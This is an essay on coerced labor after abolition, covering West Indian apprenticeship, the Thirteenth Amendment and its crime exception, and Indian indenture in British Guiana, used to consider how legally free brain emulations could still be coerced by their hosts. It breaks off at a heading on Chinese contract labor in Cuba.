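# Coerced labor after the abolition of slavery, and what it warns about legally free brain emulations

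## What abolition changed in law, and what a brain emulation is

Slavery ended in law in most British colonies in 1834 and throughout the United States in 1865, but much forced work continued in both places. Former owners, other employers and governments used compulsory apprenticeships, vagrancy laws, prison labor and debt to keep freed people in work they had not chosen. Colonial planters also brought in laborers from India and China on contracts that the criminal courts enforced. All of this counts as coerced labor, meaning work obtained by threat of punishment, confinement or loss of necessities, whatever the law calls it.

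A brain emulation is software that copies the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. None exists yet, but one could presumably do paid work, and a legislature might declare it a free person. The history of emancipation helps show how much that declaration would change, because abolition removed only part of what had forced enslaved people to work.

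### The powers that slavery joined

A slaveholder in Jamaica or Georgia held several powers over an enslaved woman at once. He owned her and her children, so he could sell them, mortgage them or leave them to his heirs. He decided what work she did and for how long, controlled where she went, and kept what her work earned. He could also punish her himself, with little interference from any court.

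These powers can easily be separated, though they look like a single thing because one man usually held them all. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, the US Supreme Court made its own list of the "badges and incidents" of slavery. Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary on the US Constitution, summarizes the list: compulsory service for another's benefit, restrictions on movement, inability to hold property or make contracts, and inability to go to court or to testify against a white person. Any of these can be imposed on a worker whom nobody owns. A sheriff can punish the worker in place of a master, a law against leaving one's job can compel work, and a debt can consume wages. The international Slavery Convention of 1926 allows for this by defining slavery as a condition in which someone exercises "any or all" of the powers that go with ownership.

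Abolition laws dealt much more directly with the ownership and sale of people than with forced labor. Britain's act of 1833 ended property in people but required many of them to keep working for their former owners for a further term. The American amendment of 1865 went further in its wording by banning compulsory service as well as slavery, but legislatures and courts still had to decide what counted as compulsion. According to Constitution Annotated, the Supreme Court held in two cases of the early 1870s that the amendment had not cancelled private contracts for the sale of slaves made before ratification, even though the people sold were now free.

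### The Thirteenth Amendment and its exception

The Thirteenth Amendment took effect on 6 December 1865, when enough states had ratified it. It bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States and any place under its jurisdiction, "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". A second section lets Congress pass laws to enforce the ban.

Unlike most of the US Constitution, the Thirteenth Amendment binds private individuals as well as governments, so a planter could violate it without the state's help. It took effect without a further statute, but it did not specify freed people's rights to make contracts, own property or give evidence. Congress began legislating on these rights in 1866, after some Southern states had passed the Black Codes, laws that denied African Americans equal rights.

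The drafters took the exception for crime from the ordinance of 1787 that had kept slavery out of the Northwest Territory, north of the Ohio River. The wording was nearly eighty years old by 1865, so it need not have been chosen as a deliberate loophole. The exception was still broad, because it does not limit which crimes may lead to forced work, and the states wrote most of the criminal law. A state that wanted laborers could make more conduct criminal. The Supreme Court set one limit in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), which held that a state may not compel someone to perform a labor contract by making the failure to perform it a crime.

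The courts also had to define "involuntary servitude." They settled on labor compelled by physical force, legal action, or threats of either. In 1988, in *United States v. Kozminski*, the Supreme Court declined to broaden that definition. Prosecutors had charged the operators of a dairy farm with forcing two people with mental disabilities to work, partly by isolating them and giving them substandard living conditions. The trial judge had told the jury that "other coercion" could count, and the Court reversed the convictions because that instruction was too broad. It added that Congress could widen the definition, and in 2000 Congress did so to include nonviolent coercion. The operator of a computer running an emulation could also impose isolation and bad living conditions without using physical force.

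Some compulsory work remained lawful after abolition. The Court has allowed military conscription and compulsory road work as duties owed to the state. In 1897 it upheld federal laws that made sailors serve out their contracts, reasoning that the law had long treated those contracts as an exception.

### The Slaughter-House remark

The Supreme Court first interpreted the amendment in a case about slaughterhouses. Louisiana had given one company a twenty-five-year monopoly on slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans, and local butchers argued that this put them in involuntary servitude. Justice Miller rejected the argument in the *Opinion of the court* of 14 April 1873. He wrote that the amendment was about personal servitude and that its obvious purpose was "to forbid all shades and conditions of African slavery".

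Miller then explained why the drafters had not used the word "slavery" alone. He wrote that it was well understood that "apprenticeship for long terms", as practiced in the West Indies when Britain abolished slavery there, could have defeated the amendment's purpose if it had named only slavery. So could turning the slaves into serfs tied to the plantation. He added that Chief Justice Chase had already used the amendment to free an apprentice held under a Maryland law. The remark was an aside in a case about butchers, and Miller offered no evidence about the West Indies. Still, it shows that the judges of 1873 regarded forced labor after abolition as a known problem that had happened before.

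Miller wrote that if Mexican peonage or the Chinese "coolie" system ever developed into slavery in the United States, the amendment could "safely be trusted to make it void". His own account of the years just after 1865 gives less reason for trust. He wrote that several Southern legislatures had quickly passed laws that left the freedom of the former slaves "of little value", while those people had lost the protection that owners had given them out of "interest and humanity". One can doubt the humanity, but the interest was real, at least where slaves were expensive, since an owner whose slave died lost a valuable piece of property. An employer who got the same labor without buying the laborer stood to lose much less.

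### A short timeline

The table lists the main events and regimes in order. Several regimes ran at the same time, and in the American South a worker could pass from one to another.

| Dates | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Britain | Parliament passes the act abolishing slavery in most of the colonies |
| 1834–1838 | British colonies | Apprenticeship: compulsory part-time unpaid work for the former owner, for a fixed term |
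| 1830s to early 20th century | Plantation colonies | Indenture: Indian and Chinese laborers work under contracts for a fixed number of years, backed by criminal penalties |
| 1865 | United States | The states ratify the Thirteenth Amendment |
| From 1865 | American South | Black Codes, and later labor laws that restrict where and for whom freed people can work |
| 1860s to 1920s | American South | Convict leasing: states and counties hire out prisoners to private employers |
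| Late 19th century to 1940s | American South | Debt peonage: workers may not leave an employer until they have paid off a debt |

Legal change was slow in the United States. The Constitution Annotated lists Supreme Court decisions against peonage from 1905, 1911, 1914, 1942 and 1944, so the Court was still striking down state laws that enabled peonage almost eighty years after the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified.

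### What an emulation would be

The economist Robin Hanson has written about working emulations for three decades. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, called them "uploads" and compared making one to moving a program onto a new type of computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. Similarly, scientists might learn how individual brain cells and synapses behave, record all the cells and synapses in a particular brain and how they connect, and run the resulting model without knowing how the whole produces thought. A good enough model would answer a question as the original person would have.

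Emulation is a stricter standard than good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or report that it did not.

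Four properties of software make an emulation's situation unlike that of any human worker.

Anyone with access to an emulation's stored state and enough spare hardware could start a copy of it. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the copy as beginning with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, then diverging from it. A copy of a trained lawyer would therefore not need to be trained again.

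An emulation's speed is adjustable. Hanson considers emulations that run from a thousand times faster than a human brain to a thousand times slower, with hardware cost roughly proportional to speed. At the fastest speed, an emulation would experience a four-year term of service, the length of the British apprenticeship, in about a day and a half of ordinary time.

Pausing an emulation means that the computer stops running it but keeps its stored state. The emulation experiences nothing while paused and can resume from the same point, perhaps years later.

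Deletion destroys the stored state. This ends the person unless another copy or backup exists, in which case only the experience since the last save is lost. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that do one short task and then end, and he thinks they would see this as choosing not to remember something rather than as dying. No emulations exist to test this forecast, and it rests on his assumption of competitive markets with little regulation.

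People disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything, and Hanson said only that it would act as if it did. A law that made emulations free persons would settle the question for legal purposes, but the philosophical question would remain open.

### How far emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. An emulation would require a complete map of the brain's wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 neurons. An image of an entire human brain at the resolution they consider would take up at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Teams have run simulations approaching the size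 of a human brain on large computers to test the hardware, but these used simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person's brain.

Brain emulation has progressed furthest in small animals. Scientists have mapped the whole central nervous system of the adult fruit fly, about 160,000 neurons. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems presented a virtual fly body connected to a brain model, which The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described as an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons. Social media posts called it a "fruit fly upload". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* treated that description as a misunderstanding and called for agreed definitions and success criteria before anyone makes such claims.

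A more careful test supports the caution. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the wiring maps of a female and a male fly as networks of simplified neurons inside simulated bodies. The wiring alone produced some behavior. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each map, and the legs resisted a push. But the network never held the body upright, and the fly tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. He had to add engineered controllers for coordinated walking and stable flight, and the walking controller came from an existing fly model. He also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had seemed to navigate by smell, and found that a hand-written rule controlled its navigation.

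Even a simulated fly that walked properly on these terms would not be an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it. Their minimum standard includes neurons modeled in several compartments and connections that form and disappear with experience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a working model of a primate's wiring on a ten-year horizon, and describes even that as a step closer to a humanlike brain. None of this gives a date for a human emulation.

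### Why emancipation is a useful comparison

An emulation runs on computers, and whoever controls those computers is its host. A statute declaring the emulation free would not by itself change who the host is. Hanson described the economic side of this dependence in 1994. He imagined copies that borrow money to buy their own brain and body, and noted that a copy that ran out of money would have to be "evicted" from both.

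He was writing about markets and population growth, so the comparison with freed people is an inference. It is based on the fact that most people who came out of slavery also owned themselves and very little else. They needed land, housing and food, which their former owners often controlled. Miller described Southern laws that required them to live on and work the soil but denied them the right to buy it. A person in that position has nominal freedom, meaning the legal status of a free person without the practical power to refuse work, leave or bargain.

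An emulation could be in a weaker position than a freed person. A freed person could physically walk off a plantation, and planters and sheriffs had to spend money and effort to bring her back. An emulation can leave only if someone transmits its stored state to another machine whose operator is willing to run it, and until then its host can stop it at any moment. But a backup held by an ally would give it a kind of security that no freed person had.

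## British colonial apprenticeship, 1834 to 1838

The West Indian apprenticeship that Justice Miller recalled in 1873 began on 1 August 1834, the day abolition took effect. Parliament had set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders for the labor they were losing, but it also let them keep much of that labor, unpaid, for four to six more years.

### What the act required

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (full text in the Irish Statute Book) made everyone on the colonial slave registers who was at least six years old an "apprenticed labourer". Whoever had been entitled to that person's work under slavery kept that right under apprenticeship, and nobody had to sign a contract. Children under six became free at once, and all children born later were free from birth.

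The length of service depended on the kind of work. Field apprentices, whom the act called "prædial", worked in agriculture or in making sugar and other colonial produce, and could be held until 1 August 1840. All other apprentices, including house servants, would be free by 1 August 1838. To stop owners from gaining two years of labor by moving servants into the field class, the act barred anyone aged twelve or over from that class unless they had regularly done such work for the year before it passed.

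A field apprentice owed at most 45 hours of unpaid work a week, but the act set no such limit for house servants. In return, the former owner had to supply whatever food, clothing, lodging and medical care local law had required for slaves. He could instead provide a provision ground, a plot of land where apprentices grew their own food, but he then had to give them time out of the 45 hours to cultivate it. Jamaica's legislature set this time at four and a half hours a week, leaving 40.5 for the estate. Apprentices could work for wages in their remaining time.

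An apprentice could buy out the rest of the term at an appraised price even if the former owner objected. Former owners could no longer send apprentices to another colony or separate them from their families by sale. But they could still sell the right to an apprentice's labor or leave it in a will, so a planter who bought an estate in 1835 could also buy the remaining years of its workers' apprenticeships.

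Parliament left the detailed rules on food, work, valuation and discipline to the colonial legislatures, but declared void any rule that contradicted the act. Sturge and Harvey, English Quakers who toured several islands to see how abolition was working, argued in *The West Indies in 1837* that this safeguard failed almost immediately. According to them, the minister who had carried the act through Parliament accepted Jamaica's local law as "adequate and satisfactory" while asking the island's Assembly to correct its faults. His acceptance entitled Jamaican slaveholders to their compensation, so Britain gave up its best means of pressing for those corrections.

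### The special magistrates

The act took the power to punish workers away from owners and overseers and gave it to special magistrates, also called stipendiary magistrates because Britain paid them a salary. An owner could no longer legally whip or imprison an apprentice, and no court could order the flogging of a woman. Apart from the higher courts, only special magistrates could hear disputes between apprentices and employers. Ordinary colonial magistrates were usually planters, so they were unlikely to judge those disputes impartially.

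The colonies had too few special magistrates for the work. The act provided for at most 100 salaries across all the colonies, none above £300 a year. In July 1837, 55 special magistrates sent in reports from Jamaica. Justus's 1838 abolitionist pamphlet, *The Evidence of the Real Merits of the Negro Apprenticeship*, quotes many of these reports. One magistrate was responsible for ten thousand apprentices. He would have needed more than two hundred eight-hour days to see each of them once for ten minutes.

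The magistrates also depended on the people they were supposed to control. Sturge and Harvey wrote that magistrates were paid inadequately and had to rely on planters' hospitality. A magistrate who angered the planters could lose his job, as A. L. Palmer did. Palmer took over a Jamaican district where his predecessors had punished apprentices harshly, and apprentices began to bring him their grievances. On one estate, managers had taken away the hoes that workers needed to grow their own food. The planters campaigned for Palmer's removal, and Palmer himself suggested an inquiry.

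The commissioners, who included two planters from a neighboring parish, criticized Palmer for applying the law "in the spirit of the English Abolition Act" and for adapting it to the understanding of free men rather than of apprentices. The governor, Sir Lionel Smith, suspended him, and the colonial secretary in London, Lord Glenelg, confirmed his dismissal.

The government sometimes opposed the planters. Smith tried to stop one of the ways they took apprentices' time. According to Justus, Glenelg also ordered the dismissal of Jamaica's advocate-general, who had prosecuted a special magistrate while opposing Smith's efforts. Still, a magistrate could not know in advance whether his superiors would support him.

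### How planters recovered control

Planters could comply with the 40.5-hour limit and still leave apprentices with little usable free time. Under the nine-hour system, an apprentice finished the compulsory work by the middle of Friday and had the rest of the day for the provision ground. Under the eight-hour system, the estate spread the work over more of the week, so the apprentice got about an extra hour a day instead of a free Friday afternoon. Provision grounds were between one and fifteen miles from the workers' houses, so an hour in the evening was often useless. Smith wrote in November 1837 that exhausted workers often reached their grounds after dark.

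Workers also had no reliable way to measure their hours. When one gang had to prove its complaint of overwork, the workers said they had stayed in the field until "they counted the stars". William Gladstone, then a member of Parliament defending apprenticeship, had mocked the claim that rearranging the same number of hours could make workers' free time worthless, but the distance they had to walk could explain it. Many estates also exceeded the legal limit. Sturge and Harvey found that Jamaican estates commonly took 45 to 50 hours a week from workers, and during the sugar harvest some shifts lasted sixteen or twenty-four hours.

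When apprenticeship began, many Jamaican planters also withdrew benefits that slaves had received by custom but that the old slave law did not explicitly require. These included salt fish and the people assigned to cook in the field, carry water and guard the provision grounds. Jamaica's attorney general advised that apprentices were still entitled to these benefits, because a law meant to help people should not leave them worse off. His predecessor, a planter, advised that owners owed only what the slave law specified. The government did not enforce its attorney general's opinion, and the planter's reading prevailed.

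Some estates then offered the old allowances in exchange for extra work. A memorandum that Sturge and Harvey reprinted describes one such bargain for a gang of one hundred. In return for herring, rum, sugar, clothing and other goods, 34 able workers would give up their half Fridays all year, and another 13 would work seven extra hours a day for twenty weeks of the harvest. In *The West Indies in 1837*, an apprentice who served as a constable complained that his estate had stopped the salt fish and halved the clothing, and that the overseer took the workers' own time whenever he wanted it.

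Pregnant women and mothers lost the protection that the owner's self-interest had given them. Miller later said the same of freed people in the American South. Under slavery, a healthy child added to the owner's property, so he had a reason to give the mother lighter work. After 1834 her child was free. According to Sturge and Harvey, many plantations kept pregnant women in the field until the day they gave birth, and mothers could not leave work to nurse. Jamaican slave law had excused mothers of six living children from field labor, but planters now sent them back to the fields.

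The act also allowed a magistrate to bind a destitute child under twelve to the mother's employer until the child turned twenty-one. Planters pressed mothers to accept this, but the mothers refused, although they had only about a day and a half a week to support their children.

### The price of leaving early

The right to buy out the remaining term should have limited these abuses, since a badly treated worker could pay to leave. In Jamaica, three magistrates set the price: the special magistrate, a local magistrate chosen by the owner, and a third whom those two chose from the local bench. The local magistrates were nearly always planters. If the three disagreed, they usually averaged their figures, so one inflated estimate could raise the price.

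Appraisers usually estimated what the apprentice's labor was worth in a year, multiplied that by the years remaining, and often deducted a third for the risk of illness or death. A good reputation therefore raised the price of an apprentice's freedom. One special magistrate reported that owners would swear a worker was highly valuable after recently calling the same worker the worst on the estate to secure a conviction. Planters also classed house servants and skilled tradesmen as field apprentices, which added two years to their terms and so increased the price.

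William Hamilton, a coppersmith, had to pay £209 for his freedom although his overseer had been using him to dig holes for sugarcane. He later tried to free his son, who was about fourteen. Hamilton's witness valued the boy's work at £8 a year, and a neighboring proprietor at £26. Hamilton told the court that it was "valuing the hair on people's heads", and the special magistrate fined him £3 10s for disrespect. The court set the valuation at £22 10s.

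Many apprentices bought their freedom anyway. Sturge and Harvey printed figures showing that 998 people in Jamaica did so between August 1834 and the end of May 1836, for a total of £33,998. Another 582 paid £18,217 over the next five months. The average price fell by 8 percent, from about £34 to £31, but the average time left to serve fell by more than a fifth if people bought at a steady rate within each period. The price per year of freedom therefore rose, though the mix of people buying may also have changed.

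### Jails and treadmills

The act's rules on punishment were weakest inside colonial jails. When a special magistrate sent an apprentice to a Jamaican workhouse, the apprentice left the special magistrates' jurisdiction and came under the control of local officials. Workhouse staff could then punish prisoners in ways the act had tried to stop.

John Scoble, who traveled with Sturge and Harvey, visited the jail at Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 1836. Prisoners had to climb the steps of a turning treadmill in ten-minute spells while a driver whipped those who fell behind. Scoble saw him flog women as severely as men. When one woman could no longer climb, another prisoner held her by the arm, and the moving steps struck her legs until they bled. In Jamaica, special magistrates visiting a house of correction in 1837 found three women chained by the neck in its hospital.

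Magistrates also ordered many punishments outside the jails. According to Sturge and Harvey, sixty thousand apprentices in Jamaica received a total of a quarter of a million lashes and fifty thousand other penalties in the first two years of apprenticeship, or about 340 lashes a day. Both men were committed opponents of the system, but their figures leave out the punishments that overseers imposed illegally and never recorded. The other penalties included fines of time, which required the apprentice to do extra unpaid work for the estate, so the employer who brought the complaint could profit from a conviction.

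A district could have few complaints and still be badly run. When the special magistrate E. B. Lyon moved to the Jamaican parish of Trelawney in 1837, overseers told him that the workers were industrious and content. He soon found that overseers were locking people in estate cells for up to twenty-four hours without consulting the magistrate. The workers knew that earlier magistrates had allowed this and saw no point in complaining. Justus noted that another magistrate had reported "uninterrupted tranquillity" from the same district a year before.

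The best-known account by an apprentice is James Williams's *A Narrative of Events Since the First of August, 1834*. Williams was about eighteen and worked on the Senior family's plantation in the Jamaican parish of St. Ann. He described flogging and imprisonment under the new law, and he considered apprenticeship crueler than slavery. Abolitionists used the narrative in their 1837 campaign and had an obvious interest in such a story, but the Colonial Office sponsored an inquiry that took evidence about it in Jamaica. A 2014 edition, *A Narrative of Events*, includes this testimony, and its publisher states that the inquiry confirmed Williams's account. The special magistrates' reports of estate cells and women in chains also make his story easier to believe.

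### Was a transition necessary?

Defenders of apprenticeship argued that immediate freedom would have been reckless because the colonies' laws had been written for slavery and legislatures needed time to replace them. Ministers also claimed that slaves needed a period of preparation before they could live as full citizens. Planters feared that without compulsion freed people would leave the sugar estates, especially in Jamaica, which had plenty of vacant land.

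By 1838 the defenders could also point to official evidence. Gladstone counted only nine unfavorable reports among the 55 from Jamaica's special magistrates. Sir George Grey, a minister at the Colonial Office, told the House of Commons that abolitionists had spread incorrect information and were endangering a peaceful end to the system. Justus counted fifteen unfavorable reports in the same set and found damaging admissions in several others. The magistrate with ten thousand apprentices described his district as peaceful but thought adult apprenticeship could safely end immediately. Given what Lyon found in Trelawney, the favorable reports are weak evidence that apprentices were content.

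Antigua is a better test because it freed its slaves in 1834 without any apprenticeship. It had nearly thirty thousand slaves in 1832, and no disorder followed emancipation. In the ten years before emancipation, the island exported an average of 13,400 hogsheads of sugar a year (a hogshead was a barrel of about 1,500 pounds). According to Sturge and Harvey, exports were about 14,000 hogsheads in the first season after emancipation and 10,000 in the second. They expected a further fall in the third and blamed an eighteen-month drought. Several Antiguan planters told them that most estates cost less to run than they had under slavery.

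The first season's exports count strongly against the prediction that production would collapse as soon as compulsion ended. The later figures are harder to interpret, because nobody can separate the effect of the drought from any effect of freedom. Antigua shows that immediate emancipation could be orderly, but it does not prove that Jamaican planters would have kept their workers, because Antigua is about a fortieth the size of Jamaica and had far less land where freed people could settle.

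Evidence from Jamaica suggests that people would work for pay. Henry Hunter, who managed the Latium estate for its owner, recorded that a slave had typically dug 70 to 90 holes for sugarcane in a day, while male apprentices working for wages had dug as many as 270 and female apprentices as many as 200. The wage workers' figures appear to come from good days, so the usual difference was probably smaller, but the estate was still getting more work by paying for it.

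The colonies also made little use of the time they had asked for. Another Jamaican magistrate reported in July 1837 that he had seen no adequate preparation for the dates when apprentices would become free. Lyon had seen that, among apprentices who bought their freedom, tradesmen found work at high wages and some field laborers managed small plantations or started their own. He concluded that apprenticeship had held people back rather than prepared them. A short delay to write new laws might have been defensible, but writing them did not require six years of unpaid field labor.

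### The end of apprenticeship, and the rent question

Campaigners in Britain demanded immediate freedom. Parliament did not grant it, but in 1838 it passed an amending act, which *Legislation on the slave trade* reprints. The act stated that apprentices needed further protection and allowed governors to regulate their hours by proclamation. Planters now faced closer supervision. House servants were also due to become free on 1 August 1838, while field workers owed two more years, and most estates in Jamaica had never settled which workers belonged to which class. Keeping the field workers in service while others left would have been difficult.

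The colonial legislatures ended the system themselves. Barbados passed *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers*, which freed field workers on 1 August 1838, and Jamaica's field apprentices became free on the same day. The Barbados law also barred estates from evicting the freed workers before 1 November, except for misconduct, on penalty of £2 10s. The legislators evidently expected evictions, but the protection lasted only three months.

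Some Jamaican planters had already used housing in this way against people who bought their freedom early. Lyon reported that some managers ordered a newly freed husband or wife to leave the estate or pay an exorbitant rent, while the rest of the family remained apprentices. Robert Graham bought out the rest of his apprenticeship and immediately lost the right to enter his wife's house. He slipped in one night, and the couple prayed and sang a hymn. The overseer heard of it and sent constables to arrest him, but he escaped.

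After August 1838, freed people still lived in estate houses and grew their food on estate land, which most had used without paying rent. Jamaican planters began to charge for both and evicted tenants who would not work on their terms. A laborer could now legally refuse a job, but she might lose her home and a crop that was still in the ground.

Before full freedom, Sturge and Harvey warned that restrictive laws could leave people in a "hybrid condition" between slavery and freedom, and they recommended letting freed people buy government land. Many Jamaicans acquired land, often with the help of Baptist missionaries, and founded villages outside the estates. They already had savings and organization. The 1,580 people who bought their freedom by November 1836 had raised more than £52,000, some of it borrowed, and the Baptist mission had nearly 33,000 members and followers by March 1837.

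A house in one of these villages improved a laborer's outside option, meaning the best life she could have if she left her employer. She might still cut cane for wages, but the planter could no longer evict her for turning down the work. Planters who could not get enough labor on their own terms began to look for it abroad, including in India.

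## Indian and Chinese indentured labor

Freed people who could turn down estate work had the most bargaining power at harvest. Cut cane spoils within days, so an estate that could not find enough workers at harvest lost part of its crop. Some planters raised wages. But they were competing with Cuba and Brazil, where slaves still grew sugar, and they wanted workers who could not quit during the harvest.

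Indenture supplied laborers from India and China. Workers usually signed the contract before a sea passage, and those who broke it faced a penal sanction (a fine, jail term or forced labor), whereas ordinary contract law would have given the employer only damages. *Immigration and Incarceration in Post-Emancipation British Guiana* (Adams, Joseph Jackson and Anderson) describes how that colony, on the South American coast, came to depend on this system. Officials first tried to use a masters and servants law to keep freed people on the estates, but freed people could settle on vacant land instead, so planters adapted the law to control immigrants.

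### Gladstone's recruits

The first Indian laborers reached the British Caribbean before apprenticeship ended. They came at the request of John Gladstone, the father of William Gladstone and a merchant with plantations in British Guiana and Jamaica. He eventually received £105,781 in compensation for his slaves, according to *William Gladstone and the Question of Slavery, 1832–33* (2023). In March 1837, when field apprentices still owed more than three years of service, he wrote to the Colonial Office about bringing laborers from Bengal for five years. He argued that sugar would not pay without "a system of regular continuous labour", in a letter quoted in the National Archives' *A new system of slavery*. The government gave permission.

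The recruits came from the Chota Nagpur plateau, about 300 miles from Calcutta. Stabroek News' *The Gladstone Experiment* (2013) explains that speculators bought estates there under British rule and charged rents so high that people had to look for work in the plains, where recruiters took advantage of them. John Scoble, who had described the treadmill in Barbados, attacked Gladstone's scheme in an 1840 pamphlet, reproduced on the website TOTA. He wrote that the laborers thought they were going to work as gardeners.

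About 400 people from India landed in British Guiana in May 1838 and went to their plantations within a week. A few months later, 38 had died and 70 were on the sick list, according to the National Archives. Many ran away, believing they could walk back to Calcutta. Inspectors at Vreed-en-Hoop, one of Gladstone's estates, heard reports of flogging and of salt being put in the wounds. The courts convicted three men of brutally assaulting Indian laborers. A Colonial Office official recommended dismissing the manager and overseers of Vreed-en-Hoop, but they kept their jobs.

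Recruitment for British Guiana stopped in 1839. In February 1840 Lord John Russell, the new colonial secretary, refused to take responsibility for a measure that might cause "a dreadful loss of life" or "a new system of slavery".

Meanwhile Gladstone had secretly transferred Vreed-en-Hoop to his sons, who sold it in 1840. The governor asked the colony's law officers whether this had invalidated the workers' contracts. He doubted that enforcing the transfer without the workers' consent would be good for them (Stabroek News, 2018). Indenture was supposed to differ from slavery because the worker had agreed to it, but these workers had never agreed to work for the buyer. A planter who bought an estate during apprenticeship had acquired its apprentices' remaining terms in much the same way.

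The suspension did not last. Planters and their allies argued that migration would improve Indians' lives and relieve the colonies' labor shortage, and that proper rules would prevent the abuses. Hui and Kambhampati (2024), in *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, note that ideas of economic freedom and individual liberty were then influential among British political economists. People who held those ideas found a contract between willing parties much easier to defend than slavery, even if it sent workers across the world.

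Shipments to British Guiana resumed in 1845, stopped again in 1848, then ran from 1851 to 1917. Adams and colleagues' figures add up to about 238,500 arrivals. Mauritius, in the Indian Ocean, took roughly 450,000 Indians, more than any other colony. The table compares the main Caribbean destinations with Cuba and Peru, whose planters recruited in China.

| Destination | Workers from | Approximate arrivals | Usual first term | Slavery there |
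|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Guiana | India | 239,000 | 5 years | Already abolished |
| Trinidad | India | 144,000 | 5 years | Already abolished |
| Jamaica | India | 36,500 | 5 years | Already abolished |
| Cuba | China | 125,000 | 8 years | Lasted until 1886 |
| Peru | China | 95,000 to over 100,000 | 8 years | Ended in 1854, five years after the first Chinese arrived |

### From the village to the estate

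Once the system was established, Indian villagers usually entered it through recruiters, who earned a fee for each person they delivered and so had a reason to make the work sound better than it was. Each recruit had to appear before a magistrate, who endorsed the contract, and then waited at a depot in a port such as Calcutta while doctors examined the passengers.

The contract was in English, with translations. A magistrate's signature gave some protection against outright kidnapping, but it could not show that a person who had never seen the sea understood how far away British Guiana was, or how a court there would punish someone for staying away from work.

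The passage to the Caribbean took about three months under sail. Conditions varied widely from year to year, and in the worst season, 1856–57, about 17 percent of those who sailed from Calcutta to the West Indies died on the way. Deaths fell after officials tightened the shipping rules, although epidemics still broke out on some ships.

When the ship arrived, immigration officials divided the passengers among the estates. A recruit could not choose her employer or leave for a better one during the five-year term. The estate owed her wages, housing and medical care. She needed permission to be absent, and in British Guiana the law allowed summary arrest of an indentured worker found away from the plantation. Colonial officials maintained that they used this power only on people they had good reason to suspect of deserting.

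After five years, a worker could sign a new indenture, often for a cash bounty, or look for other work. Early contracts promised a free passage home at this point. Later rules generally required another five years in the colony first, so anyone who wanted to go home sooner had to pay for the ticket. This made a second indenture more attractive. Some workers served two terms and then either went home or took land in place of the return passage, as Adams and colleagues suppose many intended to do.

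### Prosecution and prison

Indentured workers could go to prison for things that would only have gotten a free worker fired. In 1868 a court in British Guiana sentenced an immigrant named Serkesson to 21 days of hard labor for missing work, without the option of a fine. He appealed, arguing that the magistrate had refused to hear his witnesses, but he lost and had to pay the costs. In 1870 another immigrant, Mooneah, left his employer without giving 14 days' notice. He had to choose between 21 days of hard labor and a fine of five dollars, which was about a month's wages.

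Drawing on earlier research, Adams and colleagues report that planters in British Guiana prosecuted between a fifth and a third of their indentured workers each year. The courts convicted more than 15 percent of all indentured workers a year and imprisoned about 7 percent. If every worker had run the same 7 percent risk each year, about three in ten would have gone to prison at least once during a five-year term. The true proportion was probably lower, because some workers appeared in court repeatedly. Colonial officials made this point in their defense, but admitted there were too many prosecutions.

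Magistrates dismissed 2,308 of the 5,289 labor cases they handled against immigrants in 1880, and 1,826 of 3,646, or about half, in 1910. Some of these cases failed on their merits, but others lapsed because the planter did not pursue them. A planter could frighten a worker with a summons and then drop the case, so the dismissals are mixed evidence that the courts were fair.

A conviction could also bring the planter more labor. Time in prison did not count toward the five-year term, so the worker had to make it up. From 1868, prisoners convicted under the labor laws served their sentences on estates near the prison. Planters could thus hire prisoners, possibly at a reduced price, to do the work those prisoners had been jailed for refusing. Adams and colleagues compare this arrangement to convict leasing in the American South.

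Planters also lobbied for prisons close to their estates. In the 1860s they complained that some prisoners spent five or six days traveling to and from jail, which made a sentence of a week or less pointless. The colony had three prisons in 1838 and eleven in 1917. Prison labor covered two thirds of the system's running costs in 1880 and almost all of them in 1890, and in 1900 the prisons made a profit of about $6,000. Officials therefore had a financial reason to tolerate frequent prosecutions.

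The annual rates of prosecution and imprisonment measure how harshly the law treated Indians better than the makeup of the prison population does, because the rates count only people under indenture, the group that the labor laws covered. People from India made up 43.9 percent of the colony's prisoners in 1884. Indians were 25.8 percent of the colony's population in 1871 and 42.2 percent in 1901, so they were probably overrepresented in prison, but perhaps not by very much.

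### Inquiry and abolition

Judges and magistrates who sided with the workers could come into conflict with the planters, as A. L. Palmer had in Jamaica. The Crown removed Joseph Beaumont, British Guiana's chief justice, in 1868, and he later published *The New Slavery*. George William Des Voeux had served as a magistrate in the colony before moving to a post in St. Lucia. At the end of 1869 he sent the colonial secretary a long letter charging that many magistrates deferred to the planters, that estate doctors depended on the planters for their pay and neglected the sick, and that immigrants had lost faith in the courts.

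The government appointed a commission, whose papers survive as *British Guiana, 1870-1871, Commission of Enquiry into Treatment of Immigrants*. The commissioners thought Des Voeux had overstated his case, especially against the magistrates, but they found serious faults in the labor laws and in how officials applied them. The colony passed a revised immigration law in 1873, but mass prosecutions continued, with 5,289 cases in 1880.

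Pressure from India eventually ended the system. Indian politicians objected to the treatment of migrants, particularly women, and to the humiliation of Indians serving as bound laborers across the empire. Gopal Krishna Gokhale proposed a ban in the viceroy's legislative council in 1912, but the government defeated it. By 1916 the viceroy had accepted abolition in principle. India's government halted indentured emigration in 1917, and colonial governments had cancelled the remaining contracts by 1920. British Guiana had only four prisons open by 1919, which supports Adams and colleagues' view that the colony had built the others mainly to enforce indenture.

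### Chinese contract labor in Cuba

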